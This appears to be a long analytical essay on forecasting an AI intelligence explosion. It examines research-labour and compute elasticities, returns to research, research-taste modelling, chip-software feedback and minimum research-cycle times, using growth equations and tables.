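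The cheapest proposal from Cunningham and colleagues is a survey asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But doubling is probably too small a change to tell us much. With equal weights, doubling labour alone raises research effort by 33% at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, 41% at 1 and 46% at 2. Managers would struggle to guess accurately enough to distinguish these cases. Ten times the labour would multiply research effort by 1.8, 3.2 and 4.3 respectively, so asking about ten times as many researchers would be much more useful.

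### Weak links

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, studies a similar problem for the whole economy. It treats production as a set of tasks that all have to get done. Machines take over more tasks over time, but the remaining ones hold back total output. Growth can become explosive if AI automates every task in producing both goods and ideas.

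*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) adds figures based on US history since 1950. At the paper's elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, output would rise by less than 20% if AI performed a third of the economy's work infinitely well. At an elasticity of 0.75, it would rise more than threefold.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future with automation that also speeds up the discovery of ideas. If AI continues historical patterns, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and incomes become infinite around 2060. The numbers are preliminary, and they measured past automation by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over.

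Their most interesting result for predictability comes from three runs of the slower case, which follow indistinguishable paths for the next 75 years. The runs differ in what happens to the last few tasks. In the first, people always keep 3% of tasks, and growth eventually falls to a low rate. In the second, machines take over every task, and growth explodes. In the third, people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it.

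Weak links therefore make growth slow and easy to forecast for decades, but they also obscure evidence of what comes afterwards. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) similarly expects the large gains only after AI has removed the vast majority of weak links.

Weak links don't always keep progress slow, because people can move to the tasks AI doesn't do. Suppose AI does 95% of research tasks infinitely well and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3. If human researchers stay on their current tasks, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a 3.6-fold increase in output. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a related model in which they can concentrate on the remaining 5%, which raises the limit to 72-fold.

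By definition, no research tasks in the late stage require humans, so running experiments is the most likely bottleneck. This bottleneck is harder to relieve because reassigning spare researchers doesn't add chips. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the exact elasticity of substitution between tasks would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about a software explosion. But the model leaves out experiment compute, so that figure doesn't address the dispute over experiments.

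In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus proposes looking for signs of an approaching singularity in economic statistics. He argues that the main question is how easily information technology can replace other inputs. If it can replace them easily, then as computers become cheaper, productivity growth should speed up and a growing share of income should go to capital, especially computers and software. Most of the signs he tested for were absent, and he concluded that a singularity was not near. Such tests can give forecasters some warning, though in simulations like Jones and Tonetti's the decisive differences would appear very late.

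The same approach could work inside an AI company. As automated research labour gets cheaper, the share of research spending that goes to experiments should rise if labour and compute are complements, and fall if they are substitutes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This may be a sign of substitution, but the starting share may have been tiny. Cunningham and colleagues also found no public figures for what companies spend on AI labour in research.

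### Algorithms that only pay off at large scale

The best evidence for the second specification comes from comparing old and new algorithms at different sizes. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models of several designs and measured how much compute the newer ones saved. They wanted to explain an earlier estimate that training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

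In the smallest comparisons, all the improvements tested gave a combined gain of only 7.9-fold. Most individual changes gave less than a twofold gain, and the gain from the later refinements hardly varied with scale.

The big exception was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM. Its advantage grew with the amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the advantage to about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 and several hundredfold at the scale of 2023. They could account for a total gain of about 3,360-fold by combining the transformer with the smaller improvements and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. The transformer and this rule, whose benefits both depend on scale, produced 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

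These are long extrapolations from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and small errors in the slope would change the totals a lot. The experiments also cover methods only up to 2023, before reasoning models. Still, they suggest that researchers with small compute budgets could overlook the most valuable ideas. An algorithm might even do worse than the alternatives in small tests but better in large ones.

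Researchers may also find an excellent algorithm but lack the compute to use it. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. With 100 units of compute, improving algorithm quality from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Further improvements don't raise capability until the company has more chips.

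Small experiments can mislead, as research on how to divide compute between model size and training data shows. In 2020 researchers concluded from fairly small training runs that companies should spend extra compute mainly on larger models. In 2022 a second group found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. Later work traced the first result partly to avoidable mistakes, including leaving some parameters out of the count, so more careful researchers might have got the right answer from the same small runs.

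Gundlach and colleagues' method also offers some hope that small experiments can be informative. They detected the transformer's growing advantage in tiny models by measuring how fast each design improved with compute, as well as which was ahead. Automated researchers could test every new idea this way, although it is easier in hindsight, when everyone knows which design to examine.

Cunningham and colleagues discuss a second reply. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because companies kept giving them larger runs. If chips were scarce for years, AI could look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. No one has yet put a huge amount of research labour into that problem, so past progress is a weak guide to how well AI would do.

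### Naam's critique

Naam (2026), in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, argues that it takes exponentially more resources just to keep up the current pace of progress, because ideas get harder to find. Naam estimates that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger before progress could sustain itself.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate a much smaller gap than Naam does. In their model, progress sustains itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, raises research productivity by 15%. Their rough figure for recent progress is 9%, so the effect would have to be about 1.7 times as strong. The 9% figure assumes that AI makes Anthropic's engineers four times as productive. The engineers reported that speed-up themselves, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. With a speed-up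 of 1.3 to 1.6 times, the same calculation gives a gap close to Naam's.

The two estimates could therefore differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how useful AI already is. Naam also wrote in September that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. Since then, METR has estimated that Anthropic's progress doubled in speed. That is short of runaway acceleration, but it makes the most pessimistic figures harder to defend.

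Neither calculation shows that compute is the reason for the weakness. An experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe suggests a different limit. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found some improvements cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% gain. The agents' budget covered chips as well as thinking, so they seem to have run out of good ideas before compute. More capable agents might go further and then be limited by compute.

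### Getting more from the same chips

Even if useful experiments have to resemble the largest training runs, they may not have to be the same size. Whitfill and Wu's second specification includes a factor for this, which their calculation treats as fixed. If researchers can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size, the same chips support a thousand times as many experiments. If automated researchers became ten times better at extrapolating from small runs, that would have the same effect on research as ten times as much experiment compute. A forecaster would then need to predict both the number of chips and AI's skill at designing experiments.

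Automated researchers could also choose their experiments better. Cunningham and colleagues report a test in which AI models and Anthropic's human researchers decided how to proceed with research. Anthropic's 2025 models did better than the researchers 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. But if one experiment in ten now leads to an improvement, perfect judgement could raise the success rate at most tenfold, though the improvements might also be larger.

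Other useful work needs few experiments. AI can write faster code for existing chips, which reduces the computing time each experiment needs, or build the practice tasks that companies use in reinforcement learning. AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, has already cut the training time of a language model by 1%. But code that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Gains are also limited when AI can improve only part of a system. If two processes each take half of the computing time, cutting one to zero only doubles overall efficiency.

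These replies describe several ways labour can replace compute, which makes a very low elasticity less likely, but they don't show that the elasticity is above 1. In METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham say that the evidence for any one bottleneck, including experiments, is not overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What the elasticity does to a forecast

Suppose a forecaster knows how much experiment compute a company will have but is very unsure how much research labour will come from automation. The table shows how much research effort rises when the weights are equal and compute is fixed.

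| Elasticity | 100 times the labour | 1,000 times | 10,000 times | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 10 | 32 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 | 266 | 2,550 | 84 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, a hundredfold uncertainty about AI labour changes estimated research effort by only 1%, so a forecaster can almost ignore the number of automated researchers and concentrate on chips. At an elasticity of 2, the same uncertainty makes an 84-fold difference to the estimate.

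Errors in forecasting chips matter more when research depends strongly on compute. If experiment compute grows two- to threefold a year, the possible amounts after five years span a 7.6-fold range. With a thousand times the labour, that becomes a 6.3-fold range in research effort at an elasticity of 0.5, where dependence on compute is strong, but only a 1.6-fold range at 2, where it is weak. Strong dependence therefore supports the claim that the late stage is more predictable. If dependence is weak, even a perfect chip forecast would leave most of the uncertainty.

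In Whitfill and Wu's second specification, if the largest training runs grow as fast as research compute, the number of full-size experiments never increases. If the elasticity is also near zero, research effort doesn't increase either. New chips would still make AI more capable by allowing larger training runs, but software research would not speed up, which would make this the easiest late stage to forecast.

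For now, forecasters also have to allow for uncertainty about the elasticity. If labour and compute have equal weights and compute is fixed, a thousandfold increase in labour would raise research effort about 330-fold under Whitfill and Wu's first estimate and not at all under their second. That range is more than 40 times as wide as the five-year range for chips.

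## Estimating how strongly software research feeds on itself

If a shortage of experiments doesn't hold automated researchers back, the software loop could keep speeding up or gradually slow down, depending on whether better software adds research labour faster than ideas get harder to find.

### The growth equation

Economists often model research with an equation of this form:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

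Here A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) sets the overall speed.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If it is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is 0.5, doubling them makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work.

The exponent β (beta) has the same role as in METR's eight-parameter model: the higher it is, the faster ideas get harder to find.

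While people do the research, L depends on hiring. Once AI does it, L depends on A. Suppose a company's chips can run C AI researchers when A is 1. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many, so L = CA. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ × (CA)^λ × A^(1 − β) = kA^p,

where k = δC^λ and p = 1 + λ − β.

If the growth exponent p is below 1, percentage growth slows as software improves. If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the equation gives infinite efficiency on a definite date. Real software can't become infinitely efficient, so the equation must fail before then.

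Papers use different measures for the same threshold. Many report returns to research, r, which equals λ/β. Since p − 1 equals λ − β, p passes 1 exactly when r does. The AI Futures Project reports b, the length of one doubling divided by the length of the previous one. b drops below 1 at the same point.

However, p depends on β as well as r. If r is 2, p is 2 when β is 1 but only 1.25 when β is 0.25. Progress accelerates in both cases, but much more sharply in the first.

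Cunningham and colleagues distinguish self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress without more chips or people, from an intelligence explosion, in which capabilities become infinite in finite time. In the simple equation, any p above 1 produces both. Other equations, such as dA/dt = A log A, produce only the first, because growth speeds up forever but A is finite on every date.

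### The first jump

The number of AI researchers at the start affects k but not p, though it could be very large. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how many human researchers the AI on one company's chips could match. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and people from OpenAI and Anthropic helped write the review.

The calculation starts from OpenAI's capacity to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in up to eight hours of work. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that an AI as good as a human expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

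Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, so even the low end could mean a thousandfold increase in labour. With λ at 1, research would go a thousand times as fast, and with λ at 0.5, about 32 times. A shortage of computing power for experiments could cut either figure drastically.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson expect a much smaller jump. They estimate that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and guess that full automation would shorten the doubling time to a month or two. Progress could therefore be very fast for a while even if p is below 1.

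They illustrate the two outcomes with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, its software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two copies. If the next doubling needs six papers, the two copies take three months to write them. The doubling after that needs 18 papers and takes 4.5 months, so progress fizzles out. If the second doubling needs only three papers, it takes 1.5 months. If each later doubling also needs 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the number of copies would become infinite after eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but in the second the number of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty.

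### Why small errors in the exponent matter

The table solves the growth equation for four values of p. Software efficiency starts at 1, and k is 1 per year.

| p | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Years to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 14 | 58 | 10.0 |
| 1.0 | 2.7 | 20 | 148 | 6.9 |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 35 | 1,024 | 5.0 |
| 1.2 | 3.1 | 98 | no finite value | 3.7 |

The highest figure is only 18% above the lowest after one year, but after five years one path has reached 58 and another has gone to infinity.

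A forecaster would also have to estimate k, which makes the first year's data even less useful. If efficiency grew 2.9-fold in that year, the data would fit a p of 1.1, which implies 1,024-fold growth after five years. They would also fit steady exponential growth with k about 5% higher, which implies 194-fold growth.

Changes in the growth rate are more informative than the level. By the end of the first year, growth has slowed by 9% if p is 0.9, and has sped up by 11% if p is 1.1 and by 25% if p is 1.2. To tell these cases apart, a forecaster would need to know the growth rate to within about 10%. Current estimates of software progress are much less accurate than that. They include both threefold and fivefold growth a year, and fivefold growth is 46% faster on a logarithmic scale.

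The evidence improves over time. The four paths are far apart after three years, but if p is 1.2, the equation breaks down only two years later.

The date when efficiency reaches a given level is less sensitive to p than the level on a given date. Efficiency reaches 1,000 after 3.7 years on the fastest path and 10 years on the slowest, a ratio of 2.7. That range would be a fairly good forecast for such an important event, but it requires p to be between 0.9 and 1.2, and the evidence doesn't narrow p nearly that far.

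### Measuring returns to research

Researchers can estimate r before AI does the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. If both have grown steadily, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the research workforce doubles.

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, or 1.33 doublings. Staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year, or 1.24 doublings. Dividing 1.33 by 1.24 gives an r of 1.07, just above the threshold.

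Small changes in either input can move r across 1. With the same staff growth, r is 1.28 if efficiency triples each year and 1.87 if it grows fivefold. Tadepalli's range for growth in research labour is 1.9-fold to 3.2-fold a year. With the same efficiency gain, r is 1.44 at the low end of that range and 0.80 at the high end.

Tadepalli's efficiency figure is meant to measure how many AI researchers a given set of chips could run. This depends on the cost of running a model, which may not fall as fast as the cost of training one. The most direct estimate uses the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, after allowing for better hardware. It gives 3.2-fold growth a year, which would make r about 1.36. But it covers only a few models over a short period, so Tadepalli combines it with three estimates of training efficiency.

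Other estimates come from older and narrower fields, where more data is available.

| Field | Estimate by | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running language models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision | Epoch AI | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Computer chess | Epoch AI | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

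The ranges for Tadepalli and chess are 95% intervals, and the others are 90% intervals. Davidson and Thomas Houlden also used computer vision for the first section's estimate of 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6). Forethought reports 1.6 for learning games from less data, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems, but considers these fields less relevant to advanced AI.

Most of the central estimates are above 1, which is some evidence that software progress would accelerate. They are weaker evidence than the same number of independent estimates would be, because three use computer vision and several use similar methods. Only Ho and Whitfill's language-model estimate has a range entirely above 1.

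Rates of improvement also vary widely between fields. Forethought cites work by OpenAI in which training efficiency doubled every 16 months for AI that recognises images and every 25 days for AI that plays the video game Dota. In a broader survey, close to half of the types of algorithm had hardly become more efficient over several decades. An estimate of r for one kind of research may therefore be a poor guide to r for another.

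The ranges for r look even wider when converted to ranges for p. If λ is 1, then p equals 2 − 1/r, so Davidson and Houlden's range for r puts p between −0.5 and 1.7, with a central value of about 1.2. A much smaller change in p, from 0.9 to 1.2, was enough to turn 58-fold growth over five years into infinite growth.

### How fast acceleration could become

Chan and colleagues calculate what Ho and Whitfill's estimates would mean for the pace of progress. Averaged over three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r and p are both about 1.39, and each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Starting from estimates that training efficiency was doubling every 4.5 months, they find that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

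Ho and Whitfill's λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, while most models assume that progress would less than double because researchers get in each other's way. Tadepalli's model doesn't allow λ above 1. The high figure may come from imperfect data, since Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting people who published papers in a field.

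Even if r is known exactly, the forecast could be wrong by more than two years because of λ. With r held at 1.39, the tenfold speed-up takes about 17 months if λ is 1.40, 23 months if it is 1 and 44 months if it is 0.5.

r also can't stay above 1 forever, because software will eventually approach physical limits, and nobody knows how far away those are. Oddly, this matters little for dates. With Chan and colleagues' figures, a thousandfold gain takes just under 18 months, and a millionfold gain takes only about five weeks more. In practice, companies couldn't train new models quickly enough to fit so many improvements into those weeks. But in any sharp acceleration, the location of the limit would affect what AI can eventually do far more than it would affect when the acceleration ends.

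### Reasons the estimates could be wrong

Chan and colleagues discuss several possible biases in r. They don't all point in the same direction.

The most serious reason to expect a lower value is that computing power and software improved together. Past estimates attribute the gains from algorithms such as the transformer to researchers, but these algorithms help mainly at large scale. A software loop on existing chips would lack the growth in computing power that helped produce those gains.

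Most estimates may be too low because they leave out improvements that companies make after the main training run, such as giving a model better tools. They also treat a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of AI researchers. If even a huge number of mediocre researchers can't replace one brilliant researcher, gains in capability matter more than these estimates imply.

The equation may also fail during extremely fast growth, since economists have mostly tested it on fields that grew by a few percent a year. This objection is strongest late in an explosion and gives less reason to doubt that acceleration could begin.

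Better data would help with some of these problems. Chan and colleagues ask governments to consider requiring AI companies to report how far they have automated research and how quickly their software is improving.

### Doing more kinds of research

Tadepalli splits A in the simple equation into efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already handle, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do.

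With a fixed stock of chips, software progress keeps accelerating only if AI's efficiency and the range of tasks it can do both grow fast enough. If AI becomes more efficient but can't take on new tasks, people have to do the remaining work, and their speed eventually limits progress. If it takes on new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips have to cover more tasks, with less computing power for each.

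Nobody has a full list of research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons. The steps are as follows:

1. METR's records of how long people take on its tasks show how quickly the number of tasks falls as they get longer. On this basis, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still do.
2. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power.
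3. Comparing the software part with the growth of research staff gives a return for capability similar to r. The central value is 3.45, with a 95% range from 0.60 to 8.22.

Capability therefore seems to be improving more than fast enough, but it is less clear whether efficiency is. Both conditions hold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the inputs to cover the range of published evidence.

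In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens. Explosions occur in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, but in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Knowing the exact growth rate of the time horizon, the most closely watched measure of AI progress, would remove almost none of the uncertainty, because the condition on the capability return already looks likely to hold. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months would raise that return to about 4.1.

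In the late stage, AI can by definition do every research task, so the capability condition no longer matters. The efficiency condition on its own holds in 56% of the simulations, which is still close to even odds.

### Feedback through both software and chips

An r below 1 for software doesn't rule out an explosion if AI also improves the chips it runs on. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research fields in which a discovery in one field makes research in others more productive. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

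Two feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain acceleration can do so together. As a simplified example, suppose AI does all the research on software and chips, and the number of AI researchers is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by chip performance. If a fixed share of them works in each field, growth is explosive when the r for software plus the r for chips exceeds 1. With an r of 0.8 for software and 0.5 for chips, progress in each field would slow down on its own, but the sum is 1.3, so together they accelerate.

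Davidson and colleagues ran what they call a simple simulation, based on recent trends in AI. In it, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of research in other fields leads to infinite growth within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate don't change the result if automation spreads quickly enough.

This partly supports the claim that the late stage is more predictable. If software alone can't produce an explosion, the timing depends more on chips, and better designs take effect only as factories produce chips that use them. But a forecaster has to know r for each of several fields and how strongly those fields affect one another. The example above also assumes that every chip in use improves as soon as researchers find a better design. With realistic delays, the feedback could be just as strong in the long run but take years longer to appear.

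### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model focuses on research taste, the ability to choose and interpret experiments well, much more than on the number of AI researchers. The AI Futures Project reasons that a company with plenty of AI labour will be short of computing power for experiments, so its progress will depend on how much it learns from each one.

The model measures taste in standard deviations from the median human researcher at a leading AI company. Each time effective compute grows by a given factor, taste rises by the same number of standard deviations. The model uses an exponential curve to convert taste into the value of an average experiment. It sets the steepness of that curve from an estimate of how much more the best human researcher gets from each experiment than the median one. Lifland's estimate was 3.7 times as much in December 2025 and 4 times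 in August 2026.

AI replaces each human researcher whose research taste it surpasses, and the company's overall taste is the average across the remaining humans and the AIs that replaced the others. This average rises slowly at first, because AI replaces only the researchers with the weakest taste, and faster once everyone relies on the AI's judgement.

Research effort is taste multiplied by the number of experiments, and software efficiency S grows according to

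dS/dt = S^(1 − β) × research effort.

With fixed chips, these assumptions make taste proportional to some power of software efficiency, S^m. Research effort then also scales as S^m, so the growth exponent is 1 + m − β, as in the earlier equation but with m in place of λ. If m is greater than β, better taste is enough to make progress accelerate without more chips or better coding. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity.

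The exponential curve is a weak point. The model's superintelligent AI researcher is better than the best human by twice the gap between the best human and the median researcher. If the best human gets 4 times as much from an experiment as the median, the curve implies that an AI with taste at that level would get 64 times as much. Nobody has seen a researcher that good, so there is no evidence that the curve extends that far. In some areas, perfect judgement might be worth only a few times as much as good judgement.

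With Lifland's middle parameters from December 2025, better taste alone did not cause acceleration. Each doubling of the speed-up from AI took 20% longer than the last, which corresponds to an r of about 0.8. But doublings became faster in 38% of the simulations.

The AI Futures Project's older model, built for *AI 2027*, was much more aggressive. Each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, which corresponds to an r of about 2. The team had based that value on a rough guess at how long human researchers would need to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher. For the new model, the team used how fast AI had moved through the human range on other tasks to estimate how quickly taste would improve. The middle estimate fell from well above the threshold to below it in eight months, mostly because the team changed its method.

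### From automated coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project also forecasts the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by a gap twice as large as the one between the best humans and the median professional. This period begins slightly before the late stage, because people may still contribute research taste after AI has taken over the coding.

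| Time from Automated Coder to superintelligence | Model with Lifland's parameters | Lifland's own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |

Lifland made these forecasts in December 2025. His probabilities were higher than the model's because the model left out AI's effects on chip research, chip production and the wider economy, and because automated researchers could turn to work that needs fewer experiments. He also thought the model's mistakes were more likely to make its takeoff too fast than too slow, but he gave this less weight.

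Lifland's adjustment shortens and narrows the forecast. Fitting a bell curve on a logarithmic scale to his two probabilities gives a median of about two years and a spread of about 37, compared with about four and a half years and around 400 for the model's unadjusted figures. These numbers are rough because two points can't determine the shape of a curve, but the direction is clear. Much of the model's uncertainty comes from simulations in which software progress fizzles out, and Lifland expects chips and robots to revive progress in many of those within three years.

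Even the narrower forecast is very wide. Its spread is close to the 39 in Lifland's forecast, made at the same time, of the wait for the Automated Coder.

Takeoff in the model also tends to be faster when it starts earlier. Among simulations in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, 35% are more aggressive than the older *AI 2027* model, compared with 17% of all simulations. Some parameters speed up progress both before and after coding is automated. Kokotajlo was not sure this link is real. If takeoff starts later, companies will have accumulated far more chips, which could make takeoff faster.

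In December 2025 he said this model of an intelligence explosion was the best available, but that he trusted it less on takeoff speeds than on timelines, and didn't trust it "that much" on timelines either. He expected little evidence about takeoff over the following year, and thought disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more than the parameter values.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project cited unpublished preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which tests research taste. In these results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did about as well as expert humans on tasks with checkable answers. In response, Lifland raised by about 10% his estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. Kokotajlo did not change his estimate, which was already higher.

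The same revision corrected an omission that had made takeoff too fast. The December model had let AI benefit from software improvements immediately, although a company usually has to train a new AI model first. Once the team simulated those training runs, takeoffs were somewhat slower and fewer were extremely fast.

Halstead took the omission as a sign that the model might be missing other delays. In his own forecast of the time from the Automated Coder to AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, he set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the simulations. He also set a maximum, because the model ignored the automation of chip research, and chose it at random for each simulation from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. At least half of his simulations therefore finish within five years and at least three-quarters within ten, however weak the software loop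 is. He set the maximum by judgement, and it is the part of his forecast that depends most on physical industry.

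## Finding the shortest possible research cycle

The simple growth equation leaves out the time a company needs to test new ideas and train a new model with them. In practice, progress comes in rounds, and the time each round takes is called the generation time.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), Oxford University researcher Toby Ord expects that if rounds can't get shorter than some minimum, growth during an intelligence explosion will speed up for a while and then settle at a steady rate. That would make part of the late stage more regular, although the steady rate depends on a minimum that nobody has measured.

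### Fitting infinitely many rounds into a finite time

Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time, which also depends on how much each round achieves. A round that takes two months and quadruples ability has the same doubling time as one that takes a month and doubles it. If the generation time stays at three months but each round brings a bigger gain than the last, the doubling time can shrink towards zero.

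Let Tₙ be the length of round n and ΔAₙ the ability it adds. Ord proves that ability becomes infinite on a finite date if and only if

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite.

Each round of research adds a finite amount of ability, so reaching infinite ability takes infinitely many rounds. These can all happen before a given date only if their lengths add up to a finite time. If every round takes at least a week, at most 52 or 53 fit into a year, and the total gain is finite however much each one adds. But if the rounds shrink fast enough, ability can reach infinity in a finite time even if each round adds only one point.

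Research rounds must shrink quickly for their total time to stay finite. If round n takes 1/n years, the first million rounds take about 14 years, and the total grows without limit as rounds are added. If round n takes 1/n² years, all the rounds together take less than 20 months.

The idea of a shrinking cycle is older than the current debate. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that it would halve in two years once AI labour matched human labour in computer science. In Ord's simplified version, computing speed first doubles in two years. Because the researchers are programs, they then work twice as fast and need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, so computing speed reaches infinity after four years.

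Solomonoff's equations also include spending. If each year's budget could buy, at the starting price of computing, as much AI labour as the whole human field provides, the equations reach infinity after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget they take 11.1 years, and with a hundredth, 21.5 years. A hundredfold error in spending therefore changes the time by less than fivefold. Solomonoff didn't take the infinity literally, and he thought the critical assumption was that computing costs would keep falling exponentially.

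The roboticist Hans Moravec looked for the weakest feedback that still produces an infinity. In Moravec (1999), *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, computers produce knowledge, and knowledge makes computers faster. Growth is only exponential if speed is proportional to knowledge, but it becomes infinite on a finite date if speed is proportional to knowledge squared. A later note, Moravec (2003), *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, compares two equations that are closer together:

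- dx/dt = x(1 + log x), which never reaches infinity
- dx/dt = x(1 + log x)², which reaches it at time 1

Both curves start at 1. The first reaches 1.9 at time 0.5 and 4.3 at time 0.9, while the second reaches 2.7 and then 8,100. Moravec's equations are continuous, however, and if each generation took a fixed minimum time, neither kind of feedback could produce an infinity.

### From human speed to machine speed

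Ord describes a plausible explosion in four phases:

1. People do the research, and ability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens the rounds, so growth accelerates.
3. Rounds reach their minimum length, and ability grows exponentially again, but much faster.
4. Ability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Growth is regular in the human-speed and machine-speed phases, so a forecaster can extend the recent trend. The acceleration between them is hard to forecast because the growth rate keeps changing. The levelling off is also hard to forecast, because nobody knows how high the ceiling is. The ceiling could come from the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or training data, or from a flaw in the AI that started the process. If AI keeps shortening rounds after it has taken over all the research, the late stage will begin with acceleration and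 become regular only later.

These phases describe what an intelligence explosion could look like, but Ord told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that AI improving itself probably wouldn't start one.

The machine-speed phase is also regular only if each round multiplies ability by about the same factor, which Ord finds quite plausible but does not prove. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that a fixed delay in feedback always prevents infinite growth, but that growth still accelerates forever when returns to research are above 1. A minimum generation time therefore rules out infinite growth but does not guarantee a steady trend.

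### A worked example

Suppose each round multiplies ability by 1.5. The first round takes 12 months, and each later round takes 20% less time than the one before. With no minimum round length, infinitely many rounds fit into 12/(1 − 0.8) = 60 months, so ability becomes infinite by then. The table compares this case with a minimum, or floor, of one month and of two weeks.

| | No floor | One month | Two weeks |
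|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds reach the floor | never | month 56 | month 58 |
| Ability at month 48 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Ability at month 60 | infinite | 660 | 2,200 |
| Ability at month 72 | – | 85,000 | 84 million |
| Yearly growth at the floor | – | 130-fold | 38,000-fold |
| Ability reaches 1 million | month 60 | month 79 | month 67 |

The three paths are identical for the first 55 months, so even perfect records of ability from that period would contain no information about the floor. At month 72, the two paths with floors differ in ability by a factor of about 1,000. The date on which ability reaches a million depends much less on the floor, since one path gets there in 5.6 years and the other in 6.6.

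Small changes in the floor matter because the yearly growth factor is 1.5 raised to the number of rounds in a year. Halving the floor doubles the number of rounds, which squares the growth factor. The rate at which rounds shorten also matters. Without a floor, the date of infinity moves from month 60 to month 48 if each round is 25% shorter than the last, and to month 80 if each is 15% shorter.

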